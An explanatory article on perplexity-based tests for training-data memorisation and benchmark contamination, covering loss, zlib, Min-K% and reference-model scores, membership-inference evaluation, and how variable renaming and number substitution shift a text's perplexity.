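# Perplexity-based memorisation tests and their sensitivity to variable renaming and number substitution

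## Perplexity, memorisation and exposure to training data

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. Training on a text tends to lower its perplexity, so researchers treat an unusually low value as a sign that the text was in the training data. They use such tests to look for private or copyrighted material, and to check whether a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models, leaked into training. They need indirect evidence because developers rarely publish what they train on. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, looked at the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard and found that none had disclosed its training corpus.

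However, perplexity also depends on surface details of the text, including some that don't affect its meaning. The first row below is a competition problem that *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses as a case study. The other rows are edited copies of it.

| Form | Conditions on five real numbers | Find the largest | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | a + b + c + d + e = 8 and a² + b² + c² + d² + e² = 16 | e | 16/5 |
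| Variables renamed | x + y + z + w + v = 8 and x² + y² + z² + w² + v² = 16 | v | 16/5 |
| Numbers changed | a + b + c + d + e = 10 and a² + b² + c² + d² + e² = 25 | e | 4 |

The same few lines of algebra solve the published version and the other two, but a language model assigns each version a different perplexity because the text differs.

### From tokens to perplexity

A language model works on tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a symbol or a group of digits. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score an existing text, an evaluator feeds it in and records, at each position, the probability of the token that actually follows. Multiplying hundreds of these probabilities gives a number too small to handle, so the evaluator adds up their logarithms instead. A log-probability is zero for a token the model was certain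 of, and grows more negative as the token becomes less expected. The average of these values with the sign flipped is the model's loss on the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

PPL(t₁ … tₙ) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives the five tokens of "a + b = 8" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 (invented numbers), their log-probabilities are −2.30, −0.69, −0.22, −0.69 and −3.00. These sum to −6.91 and average −1.38, so the perplexity is exp(1.38) = 3.98. On average, the model's uncertainty is about the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

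If the 8 is changed to a 10 and the model gives the new token a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 5.49. If instead "a + b = 8" occurred so often in training that the model gives the final 8 a probability of 0.9, the perplexity falls to 2.23. In both cases, only one token's probability changed. Real texts show gaps of this order too. *SrDetection* (2026), a study of code models, reports a perplexity of 1.71 for one program and between 2.03 and 2.76 for ten copies with the same logic but different surface details, such as variable and function names.

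### Four claims that a low score might support

People draw at least four conclusions when a published problem has a suspiciously low perplexity: that this exact string was in the training data, that a variant of it was, that the model has memorised it, and that the model's benchmark score is inflated. Each conclusion can be true even if the next one in the list is false.

Confusion about contamination comes partly from different ideas of what counts as the same text. Fu and colleagues define a model as contaminated on a text x if its training data contain some x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1, where b is a rule that the researcher chooses. If b requires identity, contamination means that x itself is in the training set. If b accepts paraphrases, a reworded copy is enough. Two people using different rules can therefore disagree about whether the same training set is contaminated.

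For a string whose variants stayed out, there is a controlled example. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text to which they had added between 1 and 3,162 exact copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. They added no edited copies. Exact strings also turn up where nobody would expect them. The experimenters behind *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) screened a collection of training problems from 2024 and found a problem from the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, word for word. A benchmark published after a training set is therefore not guaranteed to be absent from it. (They removed the problem before training.)

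The MATH experiment also provides a case of exposure to a variant without memorisation, if the edited problem is treated as the test item. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the test problems and, separately, changed their numbers. The training data contained a close variant of each edited problem, repeated 316 times in some runs. Accuracy on the edited problems was 0.04% or lower, no better than that of models with no contamination. This is weak evidence that the variants had no effect, because the largest model had only 344 million parameters and could not do competition mathematics to begin with. Accuracy can also miss a shift in probabilities that produces no additional correct answers. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) provides evidence of such a shift, since ten near-copies of a passage, each with four tokens replaced, left it almost as detectable as ten exact copies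 did.

Whether a model has "memorised" a text depends on the definition. The cleanest definition compares a model trained on the text with an otherwise identical model trained without it, but *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) notes that this takes far too much compute for large models, so most work tests for verbatim reproduction. For example, *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a training passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, continues with exactly the next 32. Such a strict standard can miss other effects of training. In some of the experiments in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a loss-based test picked out training texts with a score of 0.97 while the rate of verbatim extraction was zero. This section uses "memorisation" in the wider sense of any lasting effect of particular training texts, including unusually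 good prediction of them.

Verbatim reproduction can also wrongly suggest that a model was trained on a text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found that their model completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared word for word in its training data. They were repeating an experiment from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). The sequences in that paper include a slide-sharing page whose transcript opens by repeating the title already in the prompt, so a model can continue it without having seen the page. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction, and give the example of a list of codes that counts upwards.

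A model can memorise test questions without scoring higher on them. In the MATH experiment, a single copy of the test set in the training data pushed almost every model's loss on it below the floor, the lowest loss that a fitted scaling law predicted for clean data however long the training. The fitted floor was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316, a fall in perplexity from about 36 to about 1.04. Yet accuracy stayed near its baseline up to ten copies and only jumped at around a hundred. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that accuracy rose slowly at first on other benchmarks, where four copies of a question added about one percentage point and 144 copies added 19.

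A string can be in the training data without producing a measurable gain. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues found this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), where a 124-million-parameter model was trained on each benchmark question twelve times during a very long run. A score can also be inflated when the string was never in the training data. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained finished models a little further) only on variants of benchmark problems, and accuracy on the originals still rose.

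### What each edit preserves

The published problem has a short solution. For a fixed e, the other four numbers add up to 8 − e and their squares add up to 16 − e². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares, so (8 − e)² ≤ 4(16 − e²). This simplifies to 5e² ≤ 16e, so the largest possible e is 16/5.

Variable renaming replaces a name everywhere it occurs. Every line of that argument still holds with the new letters, and the answer means the same thing, though its letters change if it is a formula. The renaming must meet three conditions, which Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) build into their automatic method in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*: each old name gets its own new one, no new name may match one already in use, and constants such as π stay as they are. For example, renaming a to e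 in the published problem would merge two unknowns and lower the maximum from 3.2 to about 2.58. Within these rules, the new names can be anything. Hao and colleagues rewrite a volume formula with "monument" for the radius and "daybreak" for the height, and in another copy with strings of random letters, without changing the mathematics.

Number substitution usually preserves only the solution method. With 10 and 25 in place of 8 and 16, the inequality becomes 5e² ≤ 20e and the answer becomes 4. The variant that Liang and colleagues print renames the letters and changes the numbers to 10 and 20. The same steps then give 5(e − 2)² ≤ 0, so all five numbers must equal 2 and there is nothing to maximise. With 10 and 19, no five real numbers satisfy the conditions. Renumbering can therefore make a problem easier or harder, so a change in a model's results may reflect the change in difficulty rather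 than memory of the published text. Larger rewrites preserve less. In one by Hao and colleagues, only the plan of the proof carries over. The original buoy is a cylinder with a conical cap at each end, each cap as tall as the cylinder. The rewritten buoy has one cap, half as tall as the cylinder, and its volume for a fixed surface area is greatest when the cylinder's height is about 1.552 times its radius, up from about 0.894 in the original.

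Variants like these occur in real training pools. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes a pair of open models, reports finding problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, translated into Chinese. Some were altered to ask for the sum of the answer's numerator and denominator, which would change the answer to the problem above from 16/5 to 21. The developers also found a well-known puzzle about a short journey with 500 metres changed to 50. They removed what they found, but note that a search for matching strings would miss such copies because they share almost no word sequences with the benchmark.

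An edited copy can sit on either side of the comparison, and the two arrangements are easy to confuse:

- Training on the original and testing on a variant. This is the situation of an evaluator who suspects a leak and rewrites the benchmark. The published text should have a low perplexity and its variants a higher one.
- Training on a variant and testing on the original. This is variant contamination, and synthetic data and translation make it likely. The published text is new to the model and its perplexity may look ordinary, even if the benchmark score is inflated.

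Schaeffer and colleagues found that the benefit of contamination disappeared in the first arrangement, while Liang and colleagues found that it persisted in the second. Direction alone does not explain the difference. Liang's group fine-tuned capable models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on variants with worked answers, which could teach a model the method as well as the text. Schaeffer's models were far smaller and had little ability to build on.

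### Scoring a test

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to evaluate a membership inference test. A fair coin flip determines whether the next text comes from a pool of members or a pool of non-members. The test gives the text a score, such as its perplexity, and predicts "member" if the score is below a threshold.

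Raising the perplexity threshold correctly flags more members (true positives) but also wrongly flags more non-members (false positives). The AUC, the area under the curve that plots the rates of these two outcomes against each other, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the test ranks a random member as more likely to be in the training data than a random non-member. Suppose three members have perplexities of 2, 3 and 6, and three non-members have 4, 5 and 9. The member has the lower perplexity in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

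AUC averages a test's performance over all false positive rates, but claiming that a particular text was in the training data requires a stricter measure. The common choice is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 5% or 1%. At a false positive rate of 5%, guessing catches 5% of members. Even a test that does much better can mislead when members are scarce. If 100 of 10,000 candidate texts are members, a test that catches 20% of members at a false positive rate of 5% flags 20 members and 495 non-members, so about 4% of the flagged texts are members.

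Both figures are informative only if members and non-members differ only in membership. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark that used older Wikipedia articles as members and newer ones as non-members. A simple word-count classifier with no access to any language model identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, because the writing had changed over time. When Wang and colleagues built a cleaner comparison for the open Pythia models, the plain loss test had an AUC between 0.506 and 0.513, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

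A problem's perplexity also depends on whether it is computed over the question, the answer given the question, or both. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean token loss, and taking an exponential preserves order, so perplexity and mean loss over the same tokens must give the same AUC. Liang and colleagues report 0.544 for perplexity and 0.626 for loss on the same model and problems. The two calculations must therefore have differed, perhaps in which tokens they covered or in whether they summed or averaged the losses.

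These tests require the log-probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies, so being able to read a model's replies is not enough. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists the realistic targets as fine-tuned models with downloadable weights, and commercial interfaces that expose token probabilities. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that this requirement rules out most models available only through a commercial interface.

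## How likelihood tests reach a verdict

An evaluator has to combine a text's token log-probabilities into one score and decide which scores suggest memorisation. Perplexity alone is an unreliable guide, because some texts are easy to predict whether or not they were in the training data. Most tests proposed since 2020 try to correct for that. Some adjust the score of a single text, and others compare a whole benchmark with similar problems that the model cannot have seen.

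### Scores for a single text

The loss test scores a text by its uncorrected loss, L(x). This works only if training on a text lowers its loss by more than the loss varies among unseen texts, and that variation is large. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) notes that common texts can have very low perplexity anyway. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) searched GPT-2's output for memorised passages and found many samples with a spuriously high likelihood. A maths problem built from stock phrases such as "find the largest possible value of" is this kind of text.

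*Extracting Training Data* therefore divided a text's perplexity by its size after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, write the same idea with the loss on top:

score(x) = L(x) / zlib(x)

The compressed size measures how complex the text is without involving a language model. A repetitive passage has a low loss but also compresses well, so its ratio stays ordinary. A low loss on text that compresses badly is a stronger sign of memorisation. Because L(x) is an average per token while zlib(x) is the size of the whole text, the score falls as texts get longer, so a two-paragraph problem can look more like a member than a one-line problem with the same loss. The ratio also helps little on code. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, tested eight code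 models and got an average AUC of 0.589 for the zlib ratio and 0.612 for plain perplexity. They suspect that compressibility captures the structure of code poorly.

*Extracting Training Data* also proposed the lowercase ratio:

score(x) = PPL(x) / PPL(lowercase(x))

A memorised passage has a particular pattern of capitals, so putting it in lower case can raise its perplexity sharply. The ratio of original to lower-case perplexity is then small. The assumption is that the change matters less for text the model has not memorised. This assumption is unreliable in mathematics. A competition problem with five lower-case unknowns barely changes, so its ratio stays near 1 even if the model has memorised it. In a geometry problem where A is a corner and a is the opposite side, lowercasing merges two names and damages the problem itself. The neighbourhood test extends the idea by comparing a text's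 loss with the average loss of several lightly edited copies.

Another correction is to ask how well a second model, the reference, predicts the same text:

score(x) = L(x; target) − L(x; reference)

*Privacy Implications* instead uses the ratio of the two perplexities. The logarithm of that ratio is this difference, so the two versions rank texts identically. The reference model's perplexity on a text should be close to what the target's would have been without training on it. *Extracting Training Data* suggests two ways to get such a model: train one on entirely separate data, or take a much smaller model trained on the same data, since small models have less capacity to memorise. Both are difficult in practice. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models for the Pythia models, and most did poorly. Developers all collect data from the web, so separately built training sets overlap.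 Li and colleagues used smaller models from the same family and got an average AUC of 0.583 on the four models for which such a pair existed. They suggest that a larger code model predicts all code better, whether or not the code was in its training data.

Min-K% Prob, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), drops most of the text and averages over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

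score(x) = −(1/|S|) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), summed over the set S of least likely tokens

The assumption is that an unseen text contains a few tokens the model finds very unlikely, and that few such tokens remain after training on the text. In the earlier example, "a + b = 8", the token probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. With k set to 40%, the score is the average negative log-probability of the two least likely tokens, 2.30 and 3.00, which is 2.65. If training on the text raises the probability of the 8 to 0.9, the score falls to 1.50. The plain loss falls half as much, from 1.38 to 0.80, because it averages over all five tokens.

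This concentration on rare tokens can also go wrong. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made of common words, because such text contains no unlikely tokens. Li and colleagues found the opposite problem in code. When a program first declares a variable, its name has a low probability in members and non-members alike, and Min-K% selects those tokens. Its average AUC was 0.604 or 0.608, depending on k, which was no better than perplexity. The first mention of an unknown or a given number in a maths problem should behave similarly, since nothing earlier in the text determines it.

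Min-K%++ tries to repair this by normalising each token before averaging:

z(tᵢ) = (ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary at that position, with each token weighted by its own probability. The test then averages the lowest k% of the z values, and a high average points to membership. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.05 at two positions. At the first, a single rival token takes the remaining 0.95, and z is −4.36. At the second, 95 rivals have 0.01 each, and z is +4.36. Min-K% scores the two tokens equally, but Min-K%++ distinguishes a token that appears where the model strongly favoured another from one that stands out among many alternatives, as a memorised name or number might. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) trace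 the idea to maximum-likelihood training, which should make training texts local peaks of the model's probability.

Min-K%++ needs the full distribution over the vocabulary at every position, which closed models do not provide. It also does not always outperform plain perplexity. On Li and colleagues' code, it scored lower, at 0.569 or 0.595. *Gap-K%* (2026) continues this line of work by scoring the gap to the model's top prediction.

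The threshold for each of these formulas has to be chosen separately. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* that the right threshold depends on the model's size, how its developers trained it and what else was in the training data. Setting it requires examples known to be in or outside that data, which outsiders rarely have.

### Comparing a benchmark with unseen problems

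A test with no set threshold can compare the model's scores on the whole benchmark with its scores on similar problems that were certainly not in the training data. If the model scores equally well on both, the benchmark looks uncontaminated. This verdict depends on how similar the two sets are.

Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K (grade-school word problems), three times each. They measured perplexity over the answers only, because a developer who fine-tunes a model on questions and answers may train only on the answers. They also used a stricter measure, n-gram accuracy, for which they cut each text at five random points and counted how often the model's most likely continuation exactly matched the next n tokens.

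For each measure they computed δ, the percentage by which a model does worse on the paraphrases than on the original problems. A model that predicts 38.47% of five-token continuations on the original training problems and 21.52% on the paraphrases has δ = 44.06%. Paraphrasing alone can make a text harder or easier to predict, so they subtracted δ on the benchmark's test split from δ on its training split, which cancels any bias common to both. A large positive difference suggests that the training split leaked, and a clearly negative one suggests that the test split did.

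To check the method, Mistral-7B was trained on 1,000 benchmark problems while another 1,000 were held back. The difference, δ, was essentially zero before training and clearly positive afterwards. However, δ also rose on the held-back problems, because training on some of a benchmark's problems carries over to the others. A raised δ on the test split is therefore weak evidence that the test problems themselves leaked.

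The method ranked the Aquila2, InternLM2 and Qwen families highest among 31 released models. On GSM8K, the difference for Aquila2-7B was 75 percentage points by perplexity and 23 by five-token accuracy, while Qwen-7B scored 26 and 36. The released version of Mistral-7B scored −0.6 and 1.0. The findings had some outside support, since Aquila2's documentation acknowledges training on GSM8K data and InternLM2's technical report raises the same suspicion. But the method has a serious limit, because a positive difference does not rule out training on the test set. Aquila2-34B was accidentally trained on the entire GSM8K test set, yet its perplexity difference was +40, and a positive sign points to the training split.

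The exact-match measure also has a weakness, which is that it can miss reformatted training data. GSM8K puts four hash signs before the final answer, but Aquila2-34B consistently wrote "The answer is" there instead, which suggests that its training data contained a reformatted copy. Perplexity is less affected by such differences. Exact matching is more useful for identifying particular items. For example, Qwen-1.8B got all five continuations right for 223 GSM8K training problems, 67 MATH training problems and 25 MATH test problems.

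Paraphrases of a leaked problem are still related to it, so newly written problems make a cleaner comparison. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, from human writers who used no language models. The new problems matched GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

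Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K for some models. The Phi and Mistral families showed the most consistent drops, while the strongest models of the time showed almost none. To test whether likelihood could explain the drop, Zhang and colleagues computed each model's log-probability of the GSM8K test set per character, since models divide text into tokens differently and per-token averages would not be comparable. The rank correlation between this figure and the accuracy drop was 0.36 (p = 0.03). Their abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link much stronger, but their other rank measure, a Kendall coefficient of 0.29, fits a correlation of 0.36.

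A correlation of that size leaves plenty of exceptions:

- Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest per-character log-likelihood of all the models and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their accuracy drops were similar.
- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops and a relatively low likelihood. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a model that graded solution steps, which may have passed on GSM8K's reasoning without its text.
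- The Llemma models had high likelihoods and minimal drops. Their developers had found a very small number of GSM8K examples in the training data.

So a high likelihood did not reliably mean an inflated score, and a low one did not rule it out. Reference sets are also less reliable once models can train on them. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so models trained since then may have seen it too.

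### Exact copies in fine-tuning data

Neither study could check its verdicts against the training data of most of the models it tested. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, created the leak deliberately. For GSM8K and MATH, Sela fine-tuned small Pythia models on 300 problems plus 100 "leaked" ones, then tested whether the scores could separate the leaked problems from 100 clean ones. For HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, Sela fine-tuned on 100 tasks plus 32 leaked ones and compared the leaked tasks with 32 clean ones.

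The experiment varied how much of the model could change during training. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The training data contained one copy of each leaked problem. The table shows the share of leaked and clean problems that each test classified correctly for the 410-million-parameter model, with perplexity first and Min-K% second.

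| Fine-tuning method (trainable parameters) | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 (0.19%) | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| LoRA, rank 256 (5.9%) | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.64 |
| Full fine-tuning (100%) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.73 |

The tests barely detected the leak in the first row, but they detected the same leak perfectly on GSM8K in the last row. They measured the size of the leak's effect on the model, which grew with the model's capacity to fit the leaked data.

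The smaller numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Sela chose each threshold to fit the same problems it then classified. Under that procedure, an uninformative score would average about 0.54 with 100 leaked and 100 clean problems, and would reach 0.58 or more about one time in thirteen. With HumanEval's 32 of each, the average rises to 0.57, so chance could plausibly account for every perplexity figure in that column. The bias cannot explain results near 1.00. Sela also reports AUC, which avoids this bias, for ten copies of each leaked problem. On GSM8K with rank 8, perplexity's AUC was 0.58 for the 70-million-parameter model, 0.67 at 160 million and 0.86 at 410 million.

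The "one copy" setup also favours the tests. Training ran for three epochs (complete passes through the data), so the model processed each leaked problem three times, and leaked problems made up a quarter of the training data. Sela acknowledges that leaks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, may behave differently.

Sela mainly evaluated a test that needs only generated text. It samples 50 answers to a problem and measures how many nearly match the model's single most likely answer. With one leaked copy, its accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.53 in all nine conditions. Janicki and colleagues compared other text-only tests on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also found AUCs of about 0.5. They assumed, but could not confirm, that their older documents had been in the training data. Still, the result suggests that text-only tests are unlikely to help an evaluator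 who lacks token probabilities.

### One pass through a very large corpus

Pretraining usually exposes a model to each text about once, among billions or trillions of tokens. Duan and colleagues ran five tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, using documents from the models' training set, the Pile, and from its held-out test split. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 except on GitHub code. On the Pile's mathematics questions, the loss test scored 0.485 for the largest model, slightly worse than guessing, and the best of the five tests scored 0.512.

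They identify two causes. The first is that the models saw their training data only once. In another family of models, AUC rose roughly in line with the number of epochs. The second is that the non-member texts overlapped with the training set. In the non-member mathematics texts, an average of 72.8% of seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in the training set. Maths problems written to a template overlap in this way by design.

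The choice of non-members may explain why earlier papers reported much better results. *Detecting Pretraining Data* reported that Min-K% beat the best existing test by 7.4% in AUC on WikiMIA, a benchmark that labels Wikipedia text as seen or unseen by date. When Duan and colleagues replaced their own Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 on, the AUC of Min-K% on the same 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.517 to 0.719, and that of the reference test rose from 0.579 to 0.796. *Gap-K%* still used WikiMIA in 2026, alongside Duan and colleagues' own benchmark.

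The same illusion can arise in mathematics text without any difference in dates. On one split of the Pile's mathematics text, *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.68 for the loss test on Pythia-2.8B, and 0.67 for a classifier that doesn't use the model. In their cleaner comparison for Pythia, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and using texts from later training steps as non-members. The other attacks they tried did no better than the loss test, and no AUC was significantly above 0.5.

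These failures could mean that the tests are weak, or that seeing a text once in training leaves almost nothing to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this with LiRA, a method that needs far more computation. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a fixed pool of texts. For each text, this gives one distribution of losses from models trained on it and another from models that were not. LiRA then measures which distribution better fits the target model's loss on that text. The study used more than 4,000 models in total.

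After one epoch, AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 for models between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters, with no steady trend by size. Training for ten epochs instead of one raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. Hayes and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. One epoch therefore leaves a detectable signal, but the test picks it up unreliably even with 128 reference models trained for the purpose. Detecting that a text was in the training data also doesn't mean the model will reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, but a 90% chance of extracting even the one easiest to extract would require about 230,000 attempts.

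In October 2026, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a real development run. It repeated the last 50 billion tokens of base training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the original data order. The team prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. The reference was the developers' own run, which was identical except for those insertions and better than any reference an outside evaluator could have.

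For documents that appeared once in training, training on a document rather than its partner raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token, which lowers perplexity by about 2%. Tests without a reference had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5. The test with the perfect reference had an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, or 8.8% after normalising token by token. For research papers inserted up to 32 times, the test began to identify most members at the same false positive rate somewhere between four and eight exposures.

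Banaei and colleagues also found that research papers they never inserted gained 0.0421 per token over the reference run, more than the 0.0232 that insertion itself added for papers. This happened because the altered run had trained on more text of the same kind. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of school maths problems could give the GSM8K benchmark a lower perplexity without having trained on any of its items.

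Pooling documents works much better than judging them singly. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on the collection 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, and fourteen were enough when the reference was an official run of the same recipe with the data in a different order. With only the published checkpoint from before the final stage, the test needed 87 pairs. These results support the older comparisons of whole benchmarks, since a benchmark has hundreds or thousands of items to pool. However, the comparison problems must match the benchmark as closely as if the two sets had been split at random, which is hard to achieve and closer than paraphrases can get. The inserted documents also averaged more than 5,000 tokens per copy, while a GSM8K solution averages 98, so an evaluator would need many more than thirteen problems.

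## Why a small edit moves the score

Pooling hundreds of problems steadies a test, but each problem still contributes its own perplexity, and a new variable name or number can shift that figure without changing the method of solution. The mechanism is easiest to see in the total before averaging. Call −ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) the cost of token i. Its unit is the nat, so a token with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61 nats. The cost C(x) of a whole text is the sum over its n tokens, and its perplexity is exp(C(x)/n). If an edit adds Δ nats and leaves the number of tokens alone, it multiplies the perplexity:

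PPL(x′) = PPL(x) × exp(Δ/n)

The effect of an edit on perplexity depends on the total loss it adds, regardless of which tokens the loss falls on. Six extra nats on one surprising token have the same effect as 0.15 extra nats on each of 40 tokens. The effect is smaller in longer texts. Six extra nats raise the perplexity of a 40-token problem by 16%, but that of a 400-token solution by only 1.5%.

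The average also hides which tokens changed. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* proposes a separate membership score for each token, because a single score per text discards most of the information in the model's probabilities.

### Following one renaming

In the renamed copy of the competition problem, x, y, z, w and v replace a, b, c, d and e. A new name usually adds the most loss where it first appears, because the model can predict it only from convention. Convention helps a lot with letters. After "x + y +", z is close to certain, so five new letters add far less than five times the loss that one adds. By contrast, when Hao and colleagues call the height of a cylinder "daybreak", no convention makes that word likely.

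Later appearances are easier to predict because the model can copy them from the text so far. The problem's second condition repeats all five letters in the same order, and the question repeats the last one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a mechanism for this copying. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability that the same token comes next. It does this even for random sequences, so it also works for a name that the model has never encountered in that role.

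In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that about 60% of the tokens in a large collection of educational web pages had already appeared within the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. That figure includes words such as "the", which a model would predict without copying. Models also copy imperfectly, which raises their perplexity. When Godey and Artzi added a component that points directly at earlier tokens, the perplexity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a set of maths training data fell from 4.08 to 3.78. In a version whose layers could each look back only 256 tokens, it fell from 5.65 to 4.08. Some of the gain came from better prediction of tokens that the models did not copy, so these figures overstate the effect of imperfect copying alone.

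The model can copy a new name after its first use, so the average loss per use falls as the name recurs. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) counted names in short programs and found that a function's name appeared 1.1 times on average, a local variable 2.5 times and a parameter (an input to the function) 3.3 times. The average loss on a renamed function therefore stays close to the loss on its first use, while a renamed parameter has two or three easily predicted repeats that lower its average.

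Finally, the edit also changes the probabilities of later tokens that it leaves intact, because the model now predicts them from a different prefix. Each of these changes is usually small, but they can add up, especially if the new name is misleading. In one example from Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly completed a program that computes the average distance of a list of numbers from their mean. When the original names were replaced with names from an unrelated program, including "even_odd_count", the model instead wrote code that counted even and odd numbers. It still completed the program correctly with neutral placeholders such as "var0". This is a single case and measures generated code rather than perplexity, but it shows how a name can affect the model's predictions many tokens later.

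Changing one token can stop a model from reproducing a passage it has memorised. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) took passages that a 125-million-parameter model could continue exactly for 50 tokens after a 50-token opening, and replaced one token of the opening at a time with a random one. In one passage, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the opening cut the exact match from 50 tokens to 5. On average, though, memorised passages were harder to disrupt than non-memorised ones.

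The drop of 45 may overstate how much the output changed, because Stoehr and colleagues counted matching tokens only up to the first mismatch. The model might have produced one wrong word and then much the same sentence. A single mismatch has less effect on a perplexity test, because the evaluator supplies the actual token at every position, whatever the model would have written, and the model can go back to predicting the memorised passage.

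The program in *SrDetection* whose perplexity rose from 1.71 to 2.31 combines all of these effects. It finds the smallest ship that can carry a list of packages within D days. The edited copy renames "weights" to "cargo_weights" and "D" to "num_days", and gives the one-letter counters longer names. It also renames the function from "shipWithinDays" to "getMinimumDaysForShipping", which is misleading because the function returns a capacity, not a number of days. The average loss rose by 0.30 nats per token, so the typical token's probability fell by about a quarter. The longer names probably also split into more tokens, many of them easily predicted repeats, in which case the total loss rose by more than the average suggests.

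### How names and numbers become tokens

A single letter such as x is normally one token. A longer name may be several, with uneven losses. An ordinary word is easy to predict after its first token, but every token in a string of random letters has a high loss the first time the string appears.

A model may also copy a real-word name more easily than a random string once the name has appeared. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have some induction heads that copy one token at a time and others that copy whole words. Copying nonsense depends on the token-level heads. When the researchers disabled those heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. A model can therefore copy a real word by either route, but has to copy a random string token by token. This should give random strings slightly higher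 perplexity on repeat uses too, although the experiment did not measure perplexity.

Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ more over numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists how many tokens several model families use around the points where a number gains a digit:

| Number | Llama 3 | Gemma and Qwen | Mistral and Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
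| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
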